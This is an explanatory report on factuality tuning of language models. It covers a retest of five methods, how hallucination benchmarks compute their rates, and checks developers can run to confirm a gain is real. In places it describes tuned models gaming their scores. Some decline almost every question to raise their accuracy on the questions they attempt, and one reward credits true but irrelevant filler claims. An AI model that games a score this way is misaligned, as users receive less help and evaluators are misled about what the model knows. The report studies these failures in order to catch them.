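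The published reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plus a bonus between −2 and 2 that depends on which of four states the question is in. All answers to the same question get the same bonus, so a correct answer always earns exactly one point more than a wrong one, and declining earns no more than a wrong answer. The reward therefore gives the model no reason to say "I don't know", although truthfulness, one of the paper's two scores, gives credit for declining to answer unknown questions.

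The other score is the share of known questions that the model answers correctly. For Llama-3-8B, Dong and colleagues report an average of 74.3% on the three training datasets, compared with 61.5% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Most of that gain came from adding the state to the prompt during supervised fine-tuning, which alone reached 72.3%.

### Each method in its own setup

When retested, FLAME improved factuality by about half as much as published. Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-2-70B with FLAME, and its biographies scored 54.2% on FActScore, 2.6 points above the model trained with ordinary DPO, compared with a published difference of 5.6 points. The model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 53.9%, so most of FLAME's advantage over ordinary DPO in this run came from avoiding the drop in factuality that ordinary DPO caused.

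The retest did not reproduce the finding that FLAME preserves helpfulness. The FLAME model won 37.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the ordinary DPO model, whereas Lin and colleagues had reported 51.2%. The gap is large but has several possible causes. The original reward models were never released, so the retest used substitutes. It also used a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge because the original version had been retired.

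FactAlign gave mixed results. On 190 LongFact questions, its released model averaged 32.4 supported claims per answer, compared with 30.5 for the untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 12.0 unsupported claims, compared with 14.7. Its F1@100 was 2.7 points higher. This is probably the most encouraging result in the study, because the model made fewer errors without leaving out detail.

But when the team retrained Gemma-2B themselves, its F1@100 fell from 42.8 to 40.1. They had left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen found necessary, so they tested an incomplete version of the method.

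The FactAlign test also shows why new scores can't be compared directly with published ones. The retest used LongFact questions newly generated in 2026, and this alone shifted scores by about 19 points for identical models. Scoring one model twice on the same 64 questions gave results 1.5 points apart. The team therefore scored the tuned and untuned models in a single session.

KnowRL's reported accuracy gain on SimpleQA reproduced, but the tuned model declined most questions and got fewer right overall. On 500 questions, the released model's accuracy was 5.7%, compared with 2.0% before tuning (the published figures were 4.6% and 1.9%). This accuracy counts only attempted questions, and the share of questions declined rose from 10% to 93%. The model attempted 449 questions and got 9 right before tuning, and attempted 35 and got 2 right afterwards.

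A later version of the KnowRL paper, by Ren and colleagues, reports refusal rates. In one experiment, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, while correct answers stayed at about 1.7%. Users benefit from getting about 20 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. But accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%, so the model learned to decline more often but barely improved at choosing which questions to decline.

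When Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL models themselves, the refusal rate depended on details of the setup. Their first four runs produced models that declined at least 97% of the training questions. Two of these runs used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the published one, and the other two used the published rate but skipped the cold start. With both the published rate and the cold start, the model declined only 0.2% of questions. The reward was the same in all these runs, and neither result is much use to someone who wants a model to decline only what it doesn't know.

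FactGRPO and FAITH performed much worse in the retest than in their original papers. Chen and colleagues had reported that precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% on biographies and from 60.2% to 79.7% on AlpacaFact, a set of fact-seeking requests from real users. In the retest, it rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points. The number of supported claims per answer fell on both benchmarks, whereas the original paper had reported a rise.

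The retest of FAITH left out only the final correction step, because its training data was not available at the time. PPO added 0.3 points to the supervised model's precision on known questions, compared with 1.2 points for the same stage in the original paper. The model almost never declined to answer, even though its own state predictor classed 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the dataset. This would be expected, since the reward gives no credit for declining.

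Amatya and colleagues wrote to the teams behind all five methods. The FAITH team supplied the missing data, but too late for the experiments, and confirmed that one of the original configurations was lost. The other four teams had not replied when the paper appeared, so some discrepancies remain unexplained.

### All five on the same model

In the second stage, the team trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. GPT-4o graded the answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions. VeriScore checked the claims in about 490 biographies and 250 AlpacaFact answers. For the F1 scores in the table, another model first removed claims irrelevant to the request.

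| Model | SimpleQA: correct / declined (%) | TruthfulQA: correct (%) | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision (%) | Biographies: F1@20 | AlpacaFact: F1@19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3.4 / 81.2 | 41.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 0.325 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 85.1 | 42.4 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 0.324 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 81.3 | 43.5 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 0.326 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 82.2 | 40.3 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 0.291 | 0.500 |
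| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 41.4 | 23.1 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 0.342 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 0.036 | 0.012 |

Tuning with FLAME, FactAlign or KnowRL left the model's short answers about as accurate as before. On TruthfulQA, the tuned models scored within two points of the untuned model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On SimpleQA, tuning with FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, but only because the model attempted fewer questions.

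FactGRPO lost about 18 points on TruthfulQA, and FAITH lost about 25. Both got slightly more SimpleQA questions right, but many more wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, the untuned model answered 34 correctly and 154 wrongly, and declined the rest. The FactGRPO model answered 52 correctly and 534 wrongly, an increase of 18 right answers and 380 wrong ones. FAITH answered every question and got 951 wrong. A model that attempts more questions will usually get more right, so these small rises aren't good evidence that either model knew more.

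FAITH also has the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4%, but its F1 score is close to zero because its biographies contained an average of only 0.4 supported claims. They averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untuned model.

The only credible gain was on biographies, where FactGRPO raised F1@20 by 0.017, a statistically significant increase. But the same model's F1 on AlpacaFact was slightly below the untuned model's.

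### Why the training changed so little

Most of the changes in the table come from supervised fine-tuning, the first step of training. After that step alone, the FactGRPO model scored only 23.6% on TruthfulQA and the FAITH model 16.5%, so the reinforcement learning that followed did not cause their losses. Reinforcement learning, whether it used preference pairs or live rewards, changed each method's short-form accuracy by at most 0.7 points. On long answers, it changed precision and F1 by less than three points.

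Amatya and colleagues think the supervised step sets the format and length of the answers and leaves later training little room to change what the scores measure. This is clearest in FAITH, whose supervised data consists of short answers to trivia questions. FactGRPO's supervised examples teach the model to separate its reasoning from its answer. The tuned model did this in 83% of biographies but in under 1% of TruthfulQA responses, and its SimpleQA answers were almost five times as long as the untuned model's.

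Another explanation is that the second step was too weak to have much effect. The statistical tests could detect a difference of 0.017, so they would hardly have missed a gain of 20 points. But the FactGRPO run lasted only 400 steps, about 11% of the published training, and trained a small add-on, whereas Chen and colleagues had trained the whole model. The average reward rose by only 0.014, so we can't tell from this run what a large rise would do. Before the evaluation, Amatya and colleagues had predicted that the gain would fall far short of the published one.

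Short training can't be the whole explanation, though. In the original experiments, the supervised step alone raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5%. In the retest, which used the same 3,000 released examples, precision barely changed, from 35.1% to 35.3%. The small add-on may have learned less from them. Differences in scoring may also matter, since the same untuned model scored nine points higher in the retest. The team ran FactAlign's released model in that method's own setup. Running the original trained FactGRPO model through the common test would also help, but the team lists its availability as unclear.

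The common setup also departed from some methods in ways that could have hurt their results. FLAME is supposed to train a model on its own answers to factual prompts, but here Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from answers written by people and by the much larger Llama-2-70B, so the retest hardly followed FLAME's method. KnowRL is meant for reasoning models that mark off their reasoning. Llama-3.1 never did this on open-ended prompts, so most of the reward there carried no information.

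FAITH's poor biographies are a reason for caution about using it in a general assistant, but they are weaker evidence against the method itself, because the FAITH paper defines its task as giving short answers only. Amatya and colleagues argue that the paper presents FAITH as a general method, which is true of the title and abstract. The loss on TruthfulQA counts more heavily against FAITH, because those questions can be answered briefly.

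The team trained each method only once in the common setup, so another run might give somewhat different results, and results might also differ for larger models. They did not test Binary RAR, and their criticism of FactGRPO's reward doesn't apply directly to Binary RAR, whose reward doesn't depend on the number of claims.

That criticism concerns filler, meaning claims that are true but don't address the request. The first FactGRPO run lacked the relevance term, either by mistake or by design. In that run, the model answered a request for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa with facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and still scored 0.67 for factuality. Restoring the term made no measurable difference in such a short run, and the reward still rose with the number of filler claims.

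The reward gives credit for filler, as Chen and colleagues had worried, but there is little sign that training made this model write more of it. About two fifths of long answers contained filler for every method that produced them. In biographies, the relevance filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from the untuned model's answers and 1.1 from FactGRPO's. On AlpacaFact, it removed 4.0 from the untuned model's answers and 4.4 from FactGRPO's.

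### How much the scores depend on the scoring

Several choices about how to score answers changed a tuned model's score more than most of the tuning did. For the methods that produced long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on AlpacaFact. Extracting claims from the same answers twice produced identical lists less than half the time.

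FAITH's responses on AlpacaFact often contained no checkable claim, and VeriScore gives such responses a precision of zero. FAITH's precision was 10% with these responses included and 78% without them.

F1@K also depends on which models are pooled to set K, the median number of claims in their answers. For biographies, K was 5 when the pool included five versions of FAITH, which gave very short answers, and 29 when the pool was a single model. The same biographies from the untuned model had an F1 of 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29. Chen and colleagues had already called K "semi-arbitrary" and reported the number of supported claims instead.

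FactGRPO's one significant gain depends on the choice of K. The team had fixed K at 20 for biographies. Adding their final FactGRPO run to the pool would have raised K to 23, and the gain is not significant at 23.

The source of evidence had the largest effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untuned model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. The change also reordered the methods, moving FactGRPO from slightly below the untuned model to significantly above it. This is some reason to think that FactGRPO's small gain isn't just a result of the value chosen for K.

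Using a different judge changed the short-form scores but not the main finding. When an open model, gpt-oss-120b, regraded the TruthfulQA answers, up to a third of the grades changed and the untuned model's score rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, but FactGRPO and FAITH were still far behind.

Two of the researchers independently checked 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed with each other 78% of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim, which shows that the task is hard even for people. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not really claims.

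Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it seems to make models look less accurate than they are. If those rates held for all the untuned model's biography claims, its true precision would be about 57% (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35), not 35%. This is only a rough estimate, because the sample contained equal numbers of each label and left out the disputed claims.

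The relevance filter made a similar error. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the filtered scores probably overstate the amount of filler.

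## Whether released models rank alike on different factuality benchmarks

Amatya and colleagues could compare methods fairly because they gave every model the same test. People choosing between released models usually rely on public leaderboards, which can rank the same models differently. In mid-2026, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had a much lower hallucination rate than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one benchmark and a higher rate on another, mostly because the two benchmarks calculate the rate differently.

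### What each benchmark counts

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced a test of what models can recall without documents or web search. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The hallucination rate is

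incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, describes the rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have declined.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers in conversation. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and a second model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. According to the benchmark's website, the checker samples five claims from each legal, research or medical response and looks up the cited sources, including the full text of PDFs. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Each coding response gets one verdict.

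In one example on the website, a model's output includes the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the right paper. The claim still fails because, according to the paper, SimpleQA answers must not change over time.

SimpleQA Verified scores short answers from memory the same way as the original SimpleQA. Google's FACTS suite combines tests of answers from memory, from searching, about images and from a supplied document. The journalism group Hacks/Hackers notes in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* that the memory test uses Wikipedia as its source of correct answers, and that the benchmark also reports how often models hedge.

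The Vectara leaderboard measures faithfulness. Each model summarises supplied documents, and a classifier judges whether the documents support the summaries. Vectara replaced its original documents because the leading models' scores had become too close to tell apart.

### One model, five rates

Suppose a model is asked 100 short questions, gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. The first three rows of the table use only these counts. For the fourth row, suppose the model also cites a source for every answer, and 12 of the 60 correct answers cite a source that doesn't support them. For the last row, suppose it writes responses of five claims each, and each claim has an independent 25% chance of being wrong.

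| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 20/100 | 20% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of attempted questions | 20/80 | 25% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly (AA-Omniscience) | 20/40 | 50% |
| Claims that are wrong or badly sourced (similar to HalluHard) | 32/80 | 40% |
| Responses with at least one wrong claim | 1 − 0.75⁵ | 76% |

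A headline could truthfully give this model a hallucination rate of 20% or 76%.

The AA-Omniscience rate can also rise when a model improves. If this model learned the answers to the 20 questions it now declines, it would get 80 right and 20 wrong, and its rate would rise from 50% to 100%. Any model that answers every question in full and makes even one mistake has a rate of 100%, however much it knows.

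The AA-Omniscience rate has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how many easy questions the model gets right. Removing 30 such questions raises wrong answers from 20% to 29% of all questions and from 25% to 40% of attempted ones, but this rate stays at 50%. It is a reasonable measure of what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but a poor guide to how often a user will get a wrong answer.

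### GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5

Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave GLM-5.2's rate on AA-Omniscience as 28.1%. Sources disagree on Fable 5's rate. In June, arrowtsx.dev's blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) gave 48%, citing the public leaderboard, and The Decoder gave 55% in its coverage of the launch. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 63.6%.

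Fable 5's net score also changed, from 40 in Artificial Analysis' launch report (2026) to 43 on its *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in August, so the company may have rerun or regraded the test. All three rates put Fable 5 well above GLM-5.2. On HalluHard without web search, the order reversed, with GLM-5.2 at 74.8% and Fable 5 at 59.7%.

The next table uses the September figures for Fable 5. The two columns on wrong answers follow from the accuracy and the AA-Omniscience rate.

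| Model | Accuracy (%) | AA-Omniscience rate (%) | Wrong, share of all questions (%) | Wrong, share of right and wrong answers (%) | HalluHard, no search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 21.0 | 45.6 | 74.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 22.0 | 25.2 | 59.7 |

Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 gave wrong answers to almost the same share of questions. Fable 5's rate is more than twice as high because the denominator includes only questions the model did not answer correctly, which were 35 in 100 for Fable 5 and 75 in 100 for GLM-5.2. Of the questions each model answered, GLM-5.2 got nearly half wrong and Fable 5 about a quarter.

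The order is the same on HalluHard, which also checks claims a model has chosen to make. The choice of figure for Fable 5 hardly matters here, because a rate of 48% or 55%, combined with the launch score of 40, also implies that about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

The two benchmarks still measure different things. Fable 5's rate on HalluHard is more than double the 25% in the table, and HalluHard's design may help explain why. On HalluHard, a true claim fails if its source doesn't support it, and Fan and colleagues found that unsupported content was far more common than faulty references. Errors also carry over within a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of incorrect references reappeared in later turns.

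Benchmark results also depend on what the questions are about. Fan and colleagues found that models declined to answer questions about completely made-up things but filled in plausible-sounding details about obscure real ones. A benchmark built on invented names would therefore make the same models look more careful than one built on obscure real names.

Web search can change a model's hallucination rate by more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.5, the best model at HalluHard's launch, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was 38.2% with search, which would look far better than Opus 4.5's if compared with the Opus rate without search.

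Fable 5's scores can include answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters can pass flagged requests to that model. This happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions in the launch test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that evaluators who used the API could either turn on this fallback or count the flagged request as a failure. Without the fallback, each flagged question becomes a refusal, which would lower both Fable 5's accuracy and its hallucination rate.

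### The newest models

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced its test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, and added new ones. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it gets about 12% of questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 57% (between 51% and 63%, given rounding in the published scores). Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

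LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%. On the old version in August, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Models of this size know few of the answers, so they must have reached such rates by declining to answer nearly every question they didn't know the answer to. The rate alone therefore can't show whether a careful model knows a lot or very little.

Fable 5.2, run at different effort settings, has the three highest net scores on the leaderboard, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini 4 Argon can't have scored higher than that, so with a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy is at most about 66%. It gives at least 12 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.2, and roughly 8 to 11 fewer wrong ones.

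Fable 5.2 wins if the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, as in the net score. If the penalty is nine points, Fable 5.2 scores about −29, and Gemini 4 Argon would beat it with an accuracy of just 6%.

### Correlations between scores and with general capability

A good factuality score may partly reflect general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, correlated closely with general capability. On the newer benchmarks, the link depends on which score is used.

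Artificial Analysis noted when Fable 5 came out that accuracy on AA-Omniscience is strongly related to size among open models. On HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that more capable models consistently hallucinated less, for example from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini to GPT-5. Reasoning helped OpenAI's models but not DeepSeek's, and it could lead to longer responses with more claims to get wrong.

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate doesn't follow this pattern, since tiny models have some of the lowest rates and some very large ones have the highest. The post on arrowtsx.dev lists 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 86% for GPT-5.5, and concludes that such models never learned to say "I don't know" because of their size. Those two models do usually guess when they don't know an answer, but size can't be the whole cause, because GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, has a much lower rate. The rates also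 don't show that large models mislead users more often, as the comparison of GLM-5.2 with Fable 5 makes clear.

Scores on AA-Omniscience correlate with the same company's Intelligence Index, a common measure of general capability, partly because the index includes AA-Omniscience results. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

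The strongest published correlation is 0.991, between 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions of the same benchmark (version 1.1). Random variation in the choice of questions therefore has little effect on the overall ranking and is unlikely to explain a large disagreement with HalluHard. But the two sets of questions share a format and a grader, so their agreement is no evidence that the ranking would hold for long, cited answers. Even within the original benchmark, Jackson and colleagues found that the leading models in the six subject areas came from three different laboratories.

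When the top models on a leaderboard have close scores, chance can also reverse their order, which is the problem Vectara faced. Suppose two models hallucinate in 2.0% and 2.5% of summaries, and each summarises a separate set of 1,000 documents. The standard error of the difference is about 0.66 points, larger than the true gap of 0.5, so the worse model would score better more than a fifth of the time.

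### What successive releases can show

Comparing a model with its predecessor seems closer to an experiment than comparing models from different companies. All these results are from the original version of AA-Omniscience. The figures for Opus and GPT are from Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Earlier model → later model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
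|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 → GLM-5.2 | 24.2 → 25.1 | 29.4 → 28.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Claude Opus 5 | Up 7 points | 36 → 50 |
| Claude Fable 5 → Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.4 → 67.2 | 63.6 → 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Up 4 points | 92 → 51 |

Fable's rate rose by nine points, but that corresponds to fewer than two extra wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 also gave about as many extra right answers, so its net score stayed level.

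GPT-6 Astra gives far fewer wrong answers with no loss of accuracy, which is consistent with successful factuality tuning but doesn't show that tuning caused the result or that it did no harm. Suppose the older model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and the new one would answer 60 correctly before any training to decline. If that training makes the new model withhold six correct answers, its accuracy is 54%, which is four points higher than the older model's but six points lower than it would have been without the training.

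OpenAI would have to test the new model just before and after the training step to detect that loss. Astra also costs 2.5 times as much per token as its predecessor, so it may simply be a larger model that has learned more facts.

The closest to a fair comparison is between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.1, which have the same number of parameters. But GLM-5.2 can take in five times as much text, and it writes 43,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, most of them reasoning, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. Any of these changes, or chance, could explain a difference of about one point in accuracy. Separating these causes requires a controlled study like that of Amatya and colleagues, in which every method starts from the same model.

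## How to check that a factuality gain is not narrow

A developer who has both the tuned and the untuned model can run a controlled comparison. It makes sense to start with checks that only re-examine existing answers and end with those that need new training runs.

Before tuning, the developer should write down the score, the value of K, the judge, the test prompts and the largest acceptable loss on other abilities. Anyone who chooses these afterwards can pick whatever makes the result look best. The tuned and untuned models should then answer the same prompts in the same session. If the tuned model makes extra calls or reasons for longer, the untuned model should get an equal compute budget.

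### What the model gave up

| Check | False conclusion it prevents | What to compute | What counts against the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | The model answers better, when it only answers less often | Error rates at the same coverage, withholding the untuned model's least confident answers | The untuned model does as well |
| Forced answers | The model knows more | Accuracy when neither model may decline | No rise, or a fall |
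| Claim counts and relevance | A larger share of true claims makes a better answer | Supported, unsupported and irrelevant claims per answer | Fewer claims that are both supported and relevant |
| Equal length | The model makes fewer errors in the same amount of text | Precision after cutting the untuned model's answers to the same number of claims | The difference disappears |
| Unrelated abilities | Nothing else got worse | Scores on tests that played no part in choosing the final model | The results can't rule out an unacceptable loss |

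The risk-coverage curve gives the figures for the equal-coverage check. The equal-length check shows whether tuning does better than cutting the untuned model's answers short.

A score that combines two qualities can rise while one of them falls, so each needs to be checked separately. Huang gives a case in which DoLa raised the share of LLaMA-33B's TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. All of the gain came from informativeness, which rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, while the share of answers that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

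A correction can also replace the answer that the user wanted. Huang compares two systems, EFEC and RARR, that revised the same drafts using the same evidence. On one set of questions, EFEC raised the support score more than RARR did (12.9 points versus 8.0), but it kept the draft's original intent in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR.

The ability tests must be ones the developer has not already used, unlike the ten benchmarks that helped decide when to stop training Binary RAR. They should cover abilities that factuality tuning might damage, such as writing stories and refusing harmful requests.

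### Why "no significant drop" does not mean "no drop"

Suppose a model answers the same 200 coding questions before and after tuning. After tuning, it gets 14 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 8 right that it used to get wrong, so its score falls by 3 percentage points. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's test for such cases. The test uses only the 22 questions whose results changed. If tuning did no harm, each change is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the chance of 14 or more losses is 14%.

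That is above the usual 5% threshold, so a paper could report "no significant drop". But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −7.6 to +1.6 points, so the test was too small to rule out a loss of seven points.

In a non-inferiority test, the developer declares a margin, m, the largest loss they would accept, and assumes that the true loss is at least that big unless the data rule it out. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) checks whether the whole 95% interval for the change in score lies above −m. A one-sided test at the 5% level is slightly more lenient because it uses the lower end of a 90% interval. With a margin of 2 points, the coding example fails both tests.

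Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

Here d is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a model whose true loss equals the margin to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a harmless method an 80% chance of passing. With d = 0.12 and a margin of 2 points,

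n = (2.487 × 0.346 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,855

With that many questions, about 222 answers would change between right and wrong, and the tuned model would pass if it lost at most 12 more correct answers than it gained. Halving the margin to 1 point raises the requirement to 7,420 questions. The requirement is the same if the margin stays at 2 points but the tuned model's true loss is 1 point, because the true loss is then only 1 point below the margin.

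Singh presents this as the formula for an equivalence test, which must also rule out a large improvement. The 80% figure is correct for the one-sided test, but a harmless method would pass an equivalence test only about 60% of the time.

The 12% is the median that Singh found in 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. Factuality tuning could easily change as many answers. In the retest by Amatya and colleagues, the reinforcement learning step of FactGRPO changed 38 of the 817 TruthfulQA answers from incorrect to correct and 42 from correct to incorrect, so accuracy hardly changed. Published claims rarely meet the standard. None of the 16 claims of equivalence that Singh audited stated a margin in advance.

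A developer needs even more questions for two reasons. First, claims in the same biography are not independent, so 490 biographies with 27 claims each provide fewer than 13,000 independent observations. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for groups of related questions could triple the standard error, which would take about nine times as much data to offset. Second, a harmless method with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests will pass all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Each test therefore needs more than 80% power, or the developer can set one margin for the average and separate margins for the abilities that matter most.

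### Whether the benchmark measures factual accuracy

A multiple-choice test can reward a model for recognising what right answers look like. To check for this, a developer can train a simple classifier to pick out right answers without seeing the questions, then test it on new answers. If the classifier does much better than chance, a gain on that benchmark may come from the cues it uses. The gain is especially suspect if it appears mainly on questions the classifier gets right.

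*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. The working version Turner built with Mark Kurzeja scored only about 67%. One trick was to discard options that meant the same thing, such as "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana", because neither could be the only right answer. Another was to pick the odd one out.

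TruthfulQA's creators wrote many of its answers as paraphrases to help grade free responses, as they explained in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. They released a new version with two options per question, but it also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a small model trained on the options alone picked the right one 83% of the time.

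That model could have used almost anything in the text. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler rule with six features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, and still reached 68.9%. According to its project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly reasonable, since the questions are about popular misconceptions and the right reply is often "no". But a model could learn to say "no" more often without learning any facts.

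Models pick up these cues when they train on the benchmark. The project page describes 131 questions in which the false answers have the style of TruthfulQA's true ones. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA got 26.7% of these questions right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. After training on a cleaned set of 476 question pairs, it got 45.0%. Steering methods that compare TruthfulQA's true and false answers, such as Inference-Time Intervention, might pick up the same cues.

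Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut can exist without a particular model using it. To avoid the shortcut, they hide the answer options, let the model answer in its own words, and have a second model compare that answer with a reference.

For long answers, the developer can shuffle the responses so that each is paired with the wrong prompt, then score them again. A checker that only looks up claims will give the shuffled responses the same precision as before, so the developer can't tell from its score whether the model answered the question. Removing claims irrelevant to the prompt before scoring fixes this.

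**Leaked questions.** A model may also do well because the test questions were in its training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

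A developer can try the same with factual questions, and can search the tuning data for the people and facts in the test. Searching for exact matches is not enough, because a paraphrase or translation of a leaked question easily gets past the usual filters (Roig, 2025, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*). If the gain is much larger on questions that may have leaked than on newly written ones, that is evidence against the method. Roig generates new fictional documents and questions for each test, which works for reading tasks but can't test what a model remembers about the real world.

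**Paraphrase and repetition.** A gain on one wording, in one attempt, may not survive ordinary use. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. They sampled six answers to each prompt. Their strictest score is the chance that 16 answers, four to each prompt in the family, are all correct. If c of the six answers to one prompt are correct, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is

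C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five correct answers this is 5/15, or a third. A model that gets every answer right on three prompts and five out of six on the fourth has an ordinary accuracy of 96%, but a family score of only 33%.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the strictest score. When one of the 12 best models failed any prompt in a family of four, it usually failed only one, so a test with a single wording would often have missed the problem.

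These questions were not mainly factual, but the same method can be used for factual ones. The developer writes three paraphrases of each question and asks each version several times. If the gain appears only with the original wording, the model has probably learned the wording. The strict score is a poor choice for the main result because it magnifies small differences. If errors are independent, a model with 98% accuracy gets 16 answers in a row right 72% of the time, and one with 96% accuracy does so 52% of the time.

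The developer should grade the same answers again with another company's model and check the claims against another collection of documents. In the retest by Amatya and colleagues, changing the evidence source was enough to change the ranking of the methods. If a gain disappears under a reasonable alternative, part of it came from fitting the answers to one checker. The program that finds the final answer in a response can also affect the score. When Singh changed only that program, one model's score on school maths problems went from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical responses.

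### Whether the factuality training caused the gain

Almost any fine-tuning changes the length, format and tone of a model's answers, and these changes can raise a score by themselves. To measure this effect, the developer trains a control model for the same number of steps on data unrelated to factuality, with answers of similar length. Only the amount by which the tuned model outscores this control might be due to the factuality data. A stricter control keeps the original prompts and removes only the information about truth, by shuffling the preference labels or giving random rewards.

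A control run with random rewards can show how much of a gain comes from rewarding correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Only the 7.7-point difference can be credited to rewarding correct answers, though without the control all 29.1 points would seem to come from it.

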